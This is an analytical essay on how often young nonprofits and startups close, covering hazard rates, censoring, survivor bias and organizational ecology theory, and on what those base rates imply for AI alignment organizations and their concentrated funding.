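# How often young nonprofits and startups close, and what that implies for AI alignment organizations

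## How organizational closure is measured

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems safe and keep their behavior in line with what people intend. Most organizations in the field are only a few years old, and several of the best known have already closed or changed course. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute shut in 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) moved from technical research to advocacy in the same year, and OpenAI disbanded one alignment team in 2024 and another in February 2026, as Çıtak (2026) reported in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*. Funders will want to know whether these changes are a warning or normal for a young field. Sociologists and nonprofit scholars have studied how often organizations close for decades, but comparing their figures with those for alignment organizations requires counting the same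 thing in the same way, which is difficult.

An alignment group is an organization or standing team whose main work is alignment research. Some are independent nonprofits, such as METR and Redwood Research. Others are university groups led by a professor, companies, teams inside companies, or, like the UK's AI Security Institute, part of a government. They tend to be small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists 70 technical groups with roughly 600 full-time staff in total, and estimates that more than half of the groups have five people or fewer. The nonprofits depend largely on grants and have few places to apply for them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians to join the field, names four grantmakers.

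Suppose a grantmaker is considering a four-person nonprofit in its second year. It may know a lot about the founders but almost nothing about how long four-person nonprofits last. It can use a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in a comparable population, as a starting estimate. That population is called the reference class, and choosing it is most of the difficulty. The US government tracks millions of private businesses every year, so its figures are very reliable, but a hardware store does not depend on a foundation renewing its grant. Small nonprofits are a closer match. Research nonprofits with one main donor are closer still, but there might be only thirty with usable records, in which case one extra closure would change the yearly rate by more than three percentage points.

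McAleese faced a similar problem when readers compared the number of people working on AI safety with the number in other efforts. In the comments on a revised version of the analysis, McAleese said a reference class for AI safety was hard to pick, and gave as extremes the Apollo program, with about 400,000 people, and the law of gravitation, with only Newton. Closure rates vary far less between populations. Still, no single class is the right one, so it is probably sensible to try several and see whether the answer changes.

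### Yearly rates and survival curves

The question "What percent of businesses fail?" can mean every year or after a certain period of time, as *What Matters More*, a US Census Bureau brief, points out. The yearly closure rate, which statisticians call the hazard, is the share of organizations operating at the start of a year that close during it. A survival curve follows organizations that opened at the same time and plots the share still operating after each year, which starts at 100 percent and can only go down.

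Converting one into the other takes a line of algebra. If the same share h closes every year, then 1 − h of the organizations remain after one year, (1 − h)² after two, and (1 − h)^t after t years. Call the surviving share S and solve for h:

h = 1 − S^(1/t)

If 50 percent of organizations survive five years, h is 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or about 13 percent a year. Dividing 50 by five gives 10 percent, which is too low because fewer organizations remain each year. Sherwood News (2025), citing an Axios analysis of US labor statistics, reported that 51.6 percent of private firms from March 2019 were still operating in March 2024, which works out to a closure rate of 12.4 percent a year.

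The formula gives an average yearly closure rate, which can hide large differences between years. Among US private-sector establishments that opened in March 2013, 34.7 percent were operating ten years later, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which works out to an average closure rate of 10 percent a year. But 20.4 percent closed in the first year, and the rate over the other nine years was only about 8.8 percent a year. A funder who applies a ten-year average to a field full of one- and two-year-old groups will therefore expect too few closures, and may be alarmed by an ordinary number of them. Averages over longer periods understate early closures even more. Sherwood News reports that roughly one US firm in five reaches year 20 and about 13 percent reach year 30, which works out to yearly closure rates of about 8 and 7 percent.

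Organizations also open at different times, so researchers measure how long each one was at risk of closing in organization-years, where one organization-year is one organization observed for one year. The average yearly closure rate is the number of closures divided by the number of organization-years. For example, forty groups observed for an average of five years each supply 200 organization-years, as do a hundred groups observed for an average of two years each. Twenty closures in either set give a rate of 10 percent a year, even if the hundred groups are all young and some of the forty are older, which is one reason to report ages next to the rate.

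### Groups still running, and groups nobody recorded

Studies of closure end while some of their organizations are still running. In an invented example, a researcher stops collecting data on twelve organizations at the end of 2025. Of the four that opened in January 2020, one closed after three years, one closed after five, and two are still running. Of the eight that opened in January 2024, one closed after a year and seven are still running.

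The older four groups supply 20 organization-years and the younger eight supply 15, so three closures in 35 organization-years make a closure rate of 8.6 percent a year. A quarter of the groups closed, but that share is neither a yearly rate nor a survival rate at any particular age, since most of the twelve have had only two years in which to close. The groups that closed lasted three years on average, but that average leaves out the nine still operating. The researcher knows only that each of those nine has lasted at least two years, or at least six for the older groups. Statisticians call such observations censored. Organization-years count the time these groups have operated so far, without any guess about how long they will last.

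Leaving out the survivors also creates a false pattern over time. *Tricked by Truncation*, a paper on how new products spread, used algebra and simulations to show that omitting cases still open at the end of a study makes the event seem likelier the longer one waits. If we keep only the three of the twelve groups that closed, one of three closes in year one, one of the remaining two in year three, and the last in year five, so the closure rate appears to climb from 33 percent to 50 to 100. A dataset of only closed alignment groups would therefore make closure seem likelier with age, even if it were not.

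Survivor bias is the opposite mistake, in which organizations that closed are missing from the data. Scientific American's *The Perils of "Survivorship Bias"* illustrates it with the college dropouts who became billionaires, who are much better known than the far larger number whose companies failed. The same thing can happen with a list of organizations. If twenty groups open in 2018 and ten have closed by 2025, someone compiling a list in 2025 may find the ten survivors but only the two closed groups that were famous enough to be remembered. Two closures among twelve groups over seven years is 2.6 percent a year, while the true rate is 9.4 percent.

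Lists of this sort are common in AI safety because people mostly make them to help others find a job or a collaborator. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations*, a directory of 117 organizations, marks all of them as active, so it is useless as evidence about closure. McAleese's list does include closure years, but McAleese found groups with an AI search tool and then visited their websites to estimate their size. A group whose website lapsed in 2019 would be hard to find that way.

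The problem may be visible in the list's own history. One reader noticed that McAleese now puts more than 100 technical researchers in the field in 2016, while the 2022 edition gave fewer than 50 for that year. The reader suggested that each new search finds groups that had already been working for years. McAleese attributed the increase partly to a longer list and partly to a simpler model, which assigns each group its current headcount for every year since it opened. These explanations can both be true, but if the reader is right, the groups added late are ones that lasted long enough to be found.

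Left truncation occurs when a dataset misses organizations that closed before anyone began tracking them. The teaching publisher JoVE illustrates it with a study of factory workers that misses everyone who left before the interviews began. The usual correction is to count each organization's time from when someone began tracking it, not from when it opened. A group that opened in 2016 but entered a list in 2022 contributes organization-years only from 2022, because if it had closed in 2019 it would never have been listed.

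### The ways an organization can end

It is often impossible to tell whether an organization has closed, because organizations end in several ways and the usual records capture different ones. Payroll records show a closure when the jobs end. The Census Bureau's *BDS Methodology*, the guide to its business statistics, defines an exit as an establishment having employees one year and none the next, excluding temporary shutdowns. The Bureau of Labor Statistics follows a business through changes of name and owner, so it doesn't count a sale as a closure. Legal registers identify closures from paperwork.

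| Kind of end | What happens | Do payroll records show an end? | Do legal registers show an end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Operations stop for good | Yes, if it had paid staff | Yes, sometimes years later |
| Merger | Two organizations become one | Usually not | Yes, for at least one of them |
| Absorption | A larger organization takes over the staff or the work | Usually not | Only if the group was a legal entity |
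| Loss of legal status | A regulator or tax authority strikes it off | No | Yes |
| Dormancy | Work stops but the shell remains | Yes, if it had paid staff | Not while filings continue |
| Change of purpose | The organization carries on with different work | No | No |

The case in the bottom row appears in neither kind of record, which makes it difficult for a funder of research. Many alignment groups are also not separate legal entities, so a university group or a company team can close without any change in a register.

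Dormancy seems to be common at the edges of the field. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), by a contractor who spent several weeks mapping AI safety organizations, describes a great many websites that people started enthusiastically and never touched again. It is debatable whether these were ever organizations, but counting them would raise the closure rate considerably. The notes also describe Ought, an alignment research nonprofit that is harder to classify. In 2023 it spun off a company called Elicit, sold it the intellectual property and moved most of its staff there. A commenter added that Ought still has a board and about $8 million from selling its Elicit shares, some of which it has given away. Ought still exists legally, but it no longer operates as a research group, and most of its staff kept working elsewhere. "Change of purpose" is probably the best label, though "absorption"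 would also be reasonable.

Tax records can misrepresent whether a nonprofit has closed. *Life, Death, and Zombies* (Searing, 2020) used them to class small, young mental-health nonprofits in three New York cities as alive or dead, then interviewed people who ran or had run eight of them, four from each category. Of the four classed as dead, only one was. Another was operating normally, a third was a "zombie" that no longer pursued its mission but had never formally disbanded, and the fourth had disbanded and re-formed, with most of the same people, as a new organization with a similar purpose. One of the four classed as alive had lost its tax exemption and regained it.

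Eight cases are too few to give a rate, and the sample may well overrepresent surviving organizations, since people from a defunct one are harder to reach by email (Searing invited twenty organizations). But the United States has no definitive record of nonprofit closures, as Searing points out, so most large studies rely on this kind of paperwork. An essay from the Center for Effective Philanthropy (CEP) illustrates the "infant mortality rate" of nonprofits with the more than 275,000 that lost their tax-exempt status in 2011 for failing to comply with new rules. Some of those had presumably stopped work years earlier, and others were still operating but behind on their forms, so the figure does not measure closures in 2011, let alone the closure rate of young nonprofits.

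### What the choice of definition does to the rate

Watson and Everett's *Small Business Failure Rates* examines how much reported failure rates depend on the definition of failure, using data on 5,196 startups in 51 managed shopping centers across Australia between 1961 and 1990. More than 9 percent of the businesses failed each year if failure included every discontinuance of ownership, including sales. The rate was about 2 percent if it included only businesses that owners disposed of to prevent further losses, and under 1 percent if it included only bankruptcies. Compounded over ten years, a 9 percent annual rate implies that 39 percent of businesses survive, while a 1 percent rate implies that 90 percent do.

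Nonprofit studies can also overstate closures by counting every organization that disappears, though the problem is milder. Searing cites a 1999 study by the nonprofit scholar Mark Hager in which 73 organizations left the original panel but only 37 had closed outright. Counting all 73 as closed would have roughly doubled the closure rate.

The definition of closure can change which organizations seem most likely to close. *Defining firm exit* compared an economic definition of exit, based on employment levels, with a legal one. Firms that started larger were less likely to exit under the economic definition but more likely to exit under the legal one. The effect of age was also much steeper under the legal definition. Explanations that attribute closures to youth and small size therefore need to specify which definition they use.

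None of these definitions shows whether a closure was a failure. When the US Census Bureau surveyed owners whose businesses had opened between 1989 and 1992 and closed by 1996, 29.1 percent said the business was successful when they decided to close it. Owners retire, sell or take a better job, and a nonprofit may close because it has done what it set out to do. *Death is not a success* argues that entrepreneurship researchers often repackage failures as successes and that most exits are unsuccessful. The survey is consistent with the second claim, since about 71 percent of owners did not call their business successful. But because some closures are not failures, a closure rate is only a loose upper limit on the share of organizations that fail and close.

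For a funder who cares about the research, the most useful measure is how many organizations stopped operating, with mergers, dormancy and changes of purpose counted separately. Otherwise, a change of purpose can be recorded as a closure. For example, McAleese's table of technical groups lists MIRI as closing in 2024, while the table of non-technical groups lists it as starting that year as an advocacy organization with a staff of five.

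## The view that alignment groups close because they are young and small

Alignment groups may close for reasons that have nothing to do with alignment. Organizations close more often when they are young, and also when they are small. Researchers have found both patterns in many populations of organizations, from American labor unions to West German workplaces. Most alignment groups are both young and small. On this view, a funder who hears that three groups closed this year should ask how often other three-year-old organizations with five employees close before looking for something wrong with the field.

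Sociologists call these patterns the liability of newness and the liability of smallness. Both terms come from organizational ecology, the branch of sociology that studies foundings and closures across whole populations of organizations. The explanations for these patterns are easier to judge with an example. Suppose five researchers founded a nonprofit three years ago to study deception in AI models, and it still depends on its first grant, which runs out in six months.

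### Why new organizations close

The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe coined the phrase "liability of newness" in a 1965 chapter, *Social structure and organizations* (reprinted as Stinchcombe, 2000), and gave four reasons why new organizations are more likely to fail. People in a new organization have to learn jobs that nobody there has done before, whereas in an old one the outgoing finance manager can teach the next one how to run payroll. Someone also has to invent those jobs, and arguing over who approves spending takes time away from research. The staff are often strangers who must trust each other before they have much reason to. And a new organization lacks the settled ties that its older competitors have with the people who use their services. Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, a review of the field, call the failure to win business from an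 established competitor a key factor in new organizations' closures.

After three years, the five researchers have probably learned their jobs and got to know each other, so Stinchcombe's first three reasons explain a closure in the first year better than one in the fourth. The researchers may still lack settled ties outside the group. Their work is used mostly by other researchers and AI companies, who don't pay for it. The group depends on its funder to stay open, and one grant is a weak tie.

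Stinchcombe thought the problem was worse for new types of organizations. *Liability of Newness* quotes him as writing that these "generally involve new roles, which have to be learned." A new bakery can hire a baker with twenty years of experience, but an alignment group will find few people who have tested AI models for deception for more than two or three years, so it may go on inventing jobs for longer.

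Stinchcombe's definition of an organization excludes "social arrangements built up on the spur of the moment" for a short-run purpose, such as a political candidate's campaign committee. By that standard, three people with a six-month grant to write one paper are not an organization, and finishing the paper does not count as a closure. Someone who counts such projects as alignment groups will find a lot of turnover that the liability of newness was not meant to explain.

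### Separating age from size

Most new organizations are small, so a high closure rate among young ones could be due to their size rather than their age. To separate the two effects, researchers compare organizations of the same size at different ages, usually with a statistical model that covers all sizes at once. John Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Michael Hannan did this in 1983 for national labor unions, semiconductor manufacturers and newspaper publishers. Young organizations had higher death rates in all three populations, and accounting for size did not remove the difference. The effect of age depended on whether an organization dissolved or merged, which is another reason to count those outcomes separately.

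Size affects the risk of closing separately from age. Fackler, Schnabel and Wagner (2016), in *Establishment exits in Germany*, used data on West German workplaces from 1975 to 2006 and found that the risk of closing fell with size and was substantially higher for young workplaces. Singh and Lumsden list several reasons small organizations might be at a disadvantage: they have more trouble raising capital, they spend more of their effort on government rules, tax law encourages their owners to sell to larger firms, and they can't offer employees the stability or internal promotions that a large employer can.

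The tax argument does not apply to nonprofits, because they have no owners who could sell them. But the argument about employees may be stronger for alignment groups than for most small organizations, because they compete for researchers with some of the richest companies in the world. If one of the five researchers leaves for an AI company, the group loses a fifth of its staff and perhaps the only person who understood half of its code.

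An organization in trouble often loses staff before it closes, so it looks small in its last year partly because it is closing. Measuring size at founding avoids this problem, but *Defining firm exit* found that the direction of the effect then depends on whether closure means the end of jobs or of legal status. The liability of smallness is therefore safest to claim when closure means the end of operations.

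Youth and size do not explain every ending in the field. The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and MIRI in 2000, so neither was young in 2024. Organizational ecologists also have explanations for why old organizations close. *Unpacking the Liability of Aging* (Ruef, 2002) describes a liability of obsolescence, in which an organization keeps its early habits while the world changes, and a liability of senescence, in which rules and entrenched leaders accumulate until the organization works badly even if the world stays the same. These may well apply to the two institutes, but they are different from the claim that alignment groups close because they are new. That claim is much more plausible for the many small, little-known groups than for the famous cases that made people worry about turnover.

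### Reliability, and what happens when an organization changes

In 1984 Hannan and Freeman offered another explanation for why old organizations last longer, arguing that modern societies favor organizations that are reliable and can account for what they do. A foundation, for example, wants a grantee to produce work of similar quality each year and to explain where the money went. To do this, an organization must be able to reproduce its structure from one day to the next, which takes routines and acceptance by outsiders. Both build up with age. The same routines also make an organization harder to change. Hannan and Freeman called this inertia and saw it as a by-product of the things that help an organization survive.

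In Kelly and Amburgey's (1991) account of the theory, standardized routines and institutionalization make an organization's structure more reproducible. Reproducibility increases inertia, which makes attempts at core change less likely, and core change makes failure more likely. Singh and Lumsden's examples of core features are an organization's stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy.

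Hannan and Freeman argued that an organization that changes one of these loses much of the advantage that came with age. MIRI was more than twenty years old when it moved from technical research to advocacy. By their argument, its risk of closing since then should be closer to that of a new advocacy group. The five researchers face the same problem if they switch to AI policy because their funder now prefers it.

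The argument's implications are less clear for a group that keeps its mission but drops its research agenda, which alignment groups may have to do often because AI changes so quickly. If the agenda counts as core technology, every couple of years many of these groups go back to having a new group's risk of closing, and they never get the benefit of age. If it doesn't, changing the agenda is no riskier than moving office. I don't know how to settle this from theory alone.

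The evidence on whether older organizations change less often is mixed. Singh and Lumsden report that among voluntary social service organizations and US airlines, older ones changed their core features less often, as the theory predicts, while a study of daycare centers did not find this pattern. These findings don't show whether change makes organizations close. Few studies of nonprofits have tested that, and one of them gives the theory little support.

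### Outside acceptance among Toronto's voluntary agencies

In *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, Singh, Tucker and House (1986) studied voluntary social service organizations in Toronto to find out whether young organizations close more because their staff haven't yet learned to work together or because outsiders haven't yet accepted them. Sociologists call the second problem a lack of external legitimacy.

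Acceptance mattered more. Agencies had lower death rates once they had a listing in the community directory or a charitable registration number, and so did agencies that began with larger boards. Most internal changes made no difference to death rates, but a change of chief executive lowered them. This is the opposite of what one would expect if major change made an organization as vulnerable as a new one.

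Some of the causation may run the other way, since an agency that is already doing well is more likely to register. A registration number may also help because it brings in donations. The link between board size at founding and survival is harder to explain by reverse causation, because the founders chose the board before anyone knew how the agency would do. But founders who can recruit a large board probably have other advantages too.

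For an alignment group, the nearest equivalents are tax-exempt status, a university affiliation and a board that includes people from outside the field. The five researchers could have all three by now. If they do, the Toronto results suggest that their group's risk of closing has partly fallen, even though it has only ever had one funder. If they still work through someone else's legal entity and have a board made up of their friends, surviving three years may not have reduced that risk much.

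### How starting money delays closure

Brüderl and Schüßler (1990), in *Organizational Mortality*, described a liability of adolescence, in which the closure rate starts low, rises to a peak and then falls. Under the liability of newness alone, the rate would be highest on the first day. Mark Fichman and Daniel Levinthal gave a similar account in 1991 and called the early period a honeymoon. A new organization starts with a stock of money and goodwill, so even one that is doing badly can stay open until the stock runs out.

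Ruef points out that the same pattern could have another cause. New organizations often wait months or years before hiring employees or delivering a first product, and these steps can expose a weak idea. If money is the cause, doubling the first grant should delay the peak in closures, but if closures happen because weak ideas are exposed, the peak should follow the first hires and results, whenever they come.

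Grants probably make the honeymoon end more abruptly than it does for a business, because the money stops on a known date. Suppose ten hypothetical groups each open with a two-year grant, and when it runs out, eight get another grant and two close. The closure rate is zero in the first two years and 20 percent in the third. A funder who looks after two years will think these groups are very stable, but may think the field is collapsing if they look only at the third year.

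The five researchers' group is three years old and has never had to persuade a funder to renew a grant. Its survival so far mostly reflects the length of its grant. A table of closure rates by age would place it with three-year-old businesses that have found customers, but its experience is closer to that of a business that has not yet opened. For groups like this one, time since the first renewal might be a better measure of age than time since founding.

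### Counting from the first steps

Most studies track organizations only from when they register with a government or a chamber of commerce, so they miss attempts that ended earlier. In *What Did Stinchcombe Really Mean* (2012), Aldrich and Yang argued that testing the liability of newness required a more suitable research design. In *"The liability of newness" revisited* (2017), Yang and Aldrich used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults to find people starting a business, then interviewed those people repeatedly between 2005 and 2011. They measured the age of 1,030 ventures from when the founders began trying to create them.

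In Yang and Aldrich's data, the closure rate fell throughout, from 3.1 percent a month at the start to about 1.5 percent by month 40, with no early period of low closure. Over a full year, those monthly rates would amount to 31 and 17 percent. Yang and Aldrich contrast this pattern with Brüderl and Schüßler's data on businesses registered in Munich, where the rate peaked at 1.8 percent a month, or about 20 percent a year. Elsewhere they put their own highest rate at 2.6 percent a month, still well above the Munich peak. About half of the ventures ended during the six years of interviews, but this is not a six-year survival rate, since some were already several years old at the first interview.

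These rates would make poor base rates for a nonprofit with five salaried researchers, because more than half of the ventures had a single owner and the median first-year investment was about $700. They probably apply better to the edges of the alignment field, where there are many abandoned websites and projects that never hired anyone.

Yang and Aldrich also tested what keeps a new venture open. Money invested in the first year seemed to lower the closure rate, but the effect disappeared once they accounted for money invested later. The median later investment, about $3,000, was associated with a 28 percent lower closure rate. The rate was 46 percent lower for ventures whose owners signed an agreement about their shares, and 38 percent lower for those that joined a trade association. People who expect their business to last are presumably more willing to pay a lawyer or join an association,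 so these figures likely overstate the effect of the steps themselves.

Ten years of experience in the same industry was also associated with a 20 percent lower closure rate, while experience as a manager or with earlier startups made no clear difference. Ventures whose owners had worked together before did no better, which counts slightly against Stinchcombe's argument about strangers. But only 8 percent of the ventures had such owners, so the test was weak.

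The result on later money matters most for the five researchers. A generous first grant may have protected them for a while, but if they resemble these ventures at all, their prospects now depend more on whether they get a second.

### Crowding

An organization's chances may also depend on how many others like it exist. Hannan proposed in 1986 that closure rates first fall and then rise as a population grows, a pattern known as density dependence. When there are only a few organizations of a new type, each additional one makes the type more familiar and easier to support. Once there are many, each additional one mainly competes for the same money and staff. Researchers test this by including both the number of organizations, N, and its square in a model of the closure rate:

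log h = a + bN + cN²

Here h is the closure rate. The theory predicts that b is negative and c is positive, so the closure rate should be lowest at N = −b/(2c).

Singh and Lumsden think the evidence for this is strong, especially from labor unions and breweries, though telephone companies seemed to compete from the start and voluntary social service organizations did not fit the pattern either. Carroll and Hannan replied that the studies with inconsistent results lacked data from the early years, when growing acceptance should matter most. Singh and Lumsden only partly accept this, because missing early years would not explain why the squared term also had the wrong sign.

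McAleese's list has about 70 technical groups, but nobody can say which side of the minimum alignment is on. The formula also counts a five-person nonprofit and a large company team equally, although the company team probably does far more to drive up salaries. If funding grows as fast as the number of groups, crowding may not matter. If it doesn't, the five researchers could be at greater risk than a similar group was five years ago, even if they do nothing differently.

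Crowding at the time of founding may also have a lasting effect. Carroll and Hannan suggested that organizations founded amid intense competition can't spare the resources to build good routines, or get pushed into marginal work and stay there, which leaves them weaker at every age. More hopefully, Singh and Lumsden also describe how a closure frees resources that people can use to start something new, so a wave of closures can, up to a point, be followed by a wave of foundings. For example, if an alignment group closed and several of its researchers started two others, it would add to the count of closures even if very little research stopped.

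A new organization's risk of closing can depend on how established its type is, as well as on its own age. *Paradise Lost*, a study of American communes from 1609 to 1965, found strong support for the ideas that individual communes mature and later decline, and that the commune as a type of organization gained legitimacy over time. Funders and universities are more familiar with the idea of an alignment group than they were in 2005. A group opening today should therefore be somewhat less likely to close than the early ones were at the same age, unless crowding cancels out the benefit.

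### When the average falls but no group becomes safer

All of these explanations assume that something happens to an organization as it gets older. But the closure rate can fall with age even if nothing does. Suppose that 100 groups open on the same day. Half are fragile and close at 20 percent a year for as long as they exist, and half are sturdy and close at 2 percent a year. After t years, the average closure rate among the groups still open is

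(0.20 × 0.80^t + 0.02 × 0.98^t) / (0.80^t + 0.98^t)

| Year | Fragile groups open at the start | Sturdy groups open at the start | Average closure rate that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 11.0% |
| 4 | 25.6 | 47.1 | 8.3% |
| 6 | 16.4 | 45.2 | 6.8% |
| 11 | 5.4 | 40.9 | 4.1% |

The average closure rate falls by more than half in ten years, though no group has become safer, because the fragile groups close faster and leave mostly sturdy ones. Statisticians call this unobserved heterogeneity, and Singh and Lumsden name it as an alternative explanation for the liability of newness. They add that Hannan found a falling closure rate even in models that allowed for it. Ruef, who studied 766 businesses founded between 1945 and 1999, is more doubtful about age and argues that its effects may shrink or disappear once researchers measure what resources founders have and how they use them.

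Sorting of this kind can't explain a closure rate that rises before it falls, as in the liability of adolescence. If each organization's closure rate were constant, the average could only fall, however many kinds of organizations there were. A rise therefore means that at least some organizations became more likely to close. That makes the honeymoon better evidence of real change within organizations than a simple decline is.

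The cause of the decline hardly matters for a forecast, but it matters a great deal for deciding what to do. If the example is right, a funder who knows only that a group has survived three years should expect an 8.3 percent chance of closure in the fourth, whether age made the group safer or weaker groups had simply closed earlier. If age itself makes groups safer, two more years of funding could get a struggling group through the dangerous period. If the decline comes entirely from weaker groups closing earlier, a fragile group will still be fragile after two more years of funding, and the funder would do better to find out whether the group is fragile.

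About 35 percent of the groups still open at the start of year four are fragile, so surviving three years is only modest evidence that a group is sturdy. It is even weaker evidence for the five researchers, because their grant would have kept either kind of group open. Their first real test is the grant's renewal. If the funder decides based on the quality of their work, the decision will help separate sturdy groups from fragile ones, as in the example. But if the funder turns them down because its own budget has shrunk, a sturdy group may close for reasons that have little to do with its age or size.

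## The view that reliance on a few donors makes alignment groups fragile

If nobody renews the five researchers' grant, their group will close, however old it is. On this view, funders' decisions explain more closures than youth or small size do. Young, small groups close more often mainly because they have no savings or second funder.

The idea predates the alignment field. In a 1978 book, Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued that organizations survive by getting resources from outsiders, so whoever controls a resource an organization needs has power over its survival. Scholars call this resource dependence theory. An organization is more dependent if it needs the resource badly, if the outsider can freely decide who gets it, and if few others offer it. All three conditions apply to the five researchers, because their grant pays every salary, the foundation can decline to renew it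 without giving a reason, and only a handful of other funders would consider them. A bakery also depends on its customers, but each one provides a tiny part of its income, and they rarely all leave at once.

Most nonprofits that live on donations have high revenue concentration, meaning that their income comes from one type of source. The worry about alignment groups is donor concentration, meaning that much of their income comes from one donor or from donors who tend to make the same decisions. A food bank with 5,000 small donors has only revenue concentration, but the five researchers have both.

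Dependence on a few donors may also partly explain why closure rates vary with age and size. The group of five researchers is small because its grant pays for five people, so its size partly reflects an earlier decision by its funder. The timing of the peak in closures after the honeymoon period may likewise depend on when grants come up for renewal. If so, youth and small size are partly signs of dependence, and a funder who compares alignment groups with businesses of the same age and size will miss an important cause of closure.

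Outsiders other than donors can make a group fragile too. The Future of Humanity Institute was well established and had enough willing donors when it closed, but Oxford's philosophy faculty had stopped it from hiring and raising money in 2020. Dependence can also lead a group to change its purpose instead of closing, as would happen if the five researchers switched to AI policy to please their funder.

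### Who pays for alignment research

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, through their foundation, Good Ventures. The newest figures for the whole field are in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, itself a small funder, last updated on November 1.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) | Takes general applications? |
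|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Only for some kinds of work |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | No |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | No |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | No |
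| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | Yes |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and an expected 54 percent of the 2026 total. For 2025, Manifund added up the 232 grants that two of Coefficient's funds list publicly. The 2026 figure comes from a post by a Coefficient employee, and many of the other rows are best guesses. Some money is counted twice because these funders give to each other, which makes Coefficient's share look slightly too small.

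Coefficient Giving's share doesn't change much under a different definition of the work. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and training new people for the field at $351 million. Using that number would lower its share to 69 percent. But all of these figures include work other than alignment research, such as policy, so the share for alignment research alone could be higher or lower. They also leave out what AI companies spend on their own alignment teams, each of which depends entirely on one company.

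The expected fall in Coefficient's share to 54 percent depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without the foundation, the share would be 62 percent. In June the foundation said it was finalizing safety-related grants, but by November 1 it had not published a list of them and had no way for safety researchers to apply.

The number of funders also overstates the number of independent donors. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, used to be the only donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, but Moskovitz is paying $29 million of this year's $63 million. Both men are also donors to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors share evaluators. But Coefficient also directs money from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that this came to more than $200 million in 2025. That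 is roughly a fifth of the more than $1 billion, across all causes, that Berger (2026) reported in his *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

Small groups have even fewer options than the table suggests. Funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, or 8 percent of the total. Coefficient also invites proposals for certain kinds of work, and since September it has been looking for people to found new safety organizations. That search doesn't help the five researchers, who already have an organization and mostly have to hope that one of the larger funders notices them.

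Governments and companies add some money, though less of it is independent than one might expect. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools more than £27 million from backers including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI. In the United States, two government science agencies run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year. Nvidia has promised the UK computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for safety and security research, but groups can't use that to pay salaries. The leading AI companies' joint AI Safety Fund, which started in 2023 with just over $10 million, has announced no new grantees this year and appears to be winding down.

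### When a donor disappears

The FTX Future Fund is the clearest case of a donor disappearing for reasons unrelated to its grantees. It opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and aimed to give away between $100 million and $1 billion that year. AI safety was one of its main focus areas. In November 2022 FTX went bankrupt, and the fund's staff resigned, telling grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its commitments. The exchange's creditors could also try to recover grants already paid.

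When the Future Fund collapsed, a strong group could lose its funding as easily as a weak one. Other funders partly filled the gap, according to Longterm Wiki, so a group that loses a large donor doesn't always close. If groups that relied on the Future Fund closed more often in the two years after the collapse than similar groups with other funders, that would be much better evidence for this view than any single story.

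Funds also close for more ordinary reasons. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. Its managers closed it in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of them explained that they had other work they found more valuable, and that unusual grants created legal risks for the charity that housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining money was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, and $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Longview is also closing one of its funds. Applicants may find other funders, but will have to persuade new people to support them.

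### When donors wait for each other

A donor can also cause a closure by delaying a decision. AI Safety Support, which helped people enter the field through coaching, a newsletter and help with getting grants, ran out of money while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. The person running it learned only afterwards that the fund was also short of money, and that it would already have rejected the group if the group had fallen below its usual standard.

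Another donor could have paid for the whole next year but hesitated because the fund hadn't decided. The donor assumed that the fund had money and so must be delaying because it had doubts about the group.

A delay can make a donor much less confident in a group, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a donor thinks that 60 of every 100 groups like this one are good, and that the fund is this slow with a fifth of the good ones and half of the weak ones. That makes 12 good groups and 20 weak ones with delayed decisions, so the donor lowers the chance that this group is good from 60 percent to 38 percent. If the donor knew that the fund was slow with everyone because it had run out of money, the delay would not be evidence about the group's quality, and the estimate should stay at 60 percent.

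Burnout was also a cause. The person running AI Safety Support no longer wanted the job even with full funding, although months of waiting may have contributed to the burnout. The legal charity survived and went on supporting other projects, so "dormancy" is a better label than "closure". AI Safety Support also did field-building (helping a field grow) rather than alignment research. The same thing could still easily happen to the five researchers, since few donors can judge research on deception themselves and many will want to know what a better-informed funder thinks.

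### When funders set a high bar for one kind of work

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It lobbied the US Congress for strong safety laws rather than doing alignment research. In two years its staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional staffers. A former employee blamed funders for setting the bar for funding advocacy too high. Funders worried that lobbying could backfire, for instance by making AI safety a partisan issue, and that a mediocre group might use up policymakers' attention. The former employee estimated that less than 3 percent of AI safety money went to direct advocacy, but called the estimate very rough and thought anything from 1 to 15 percent was plausible.

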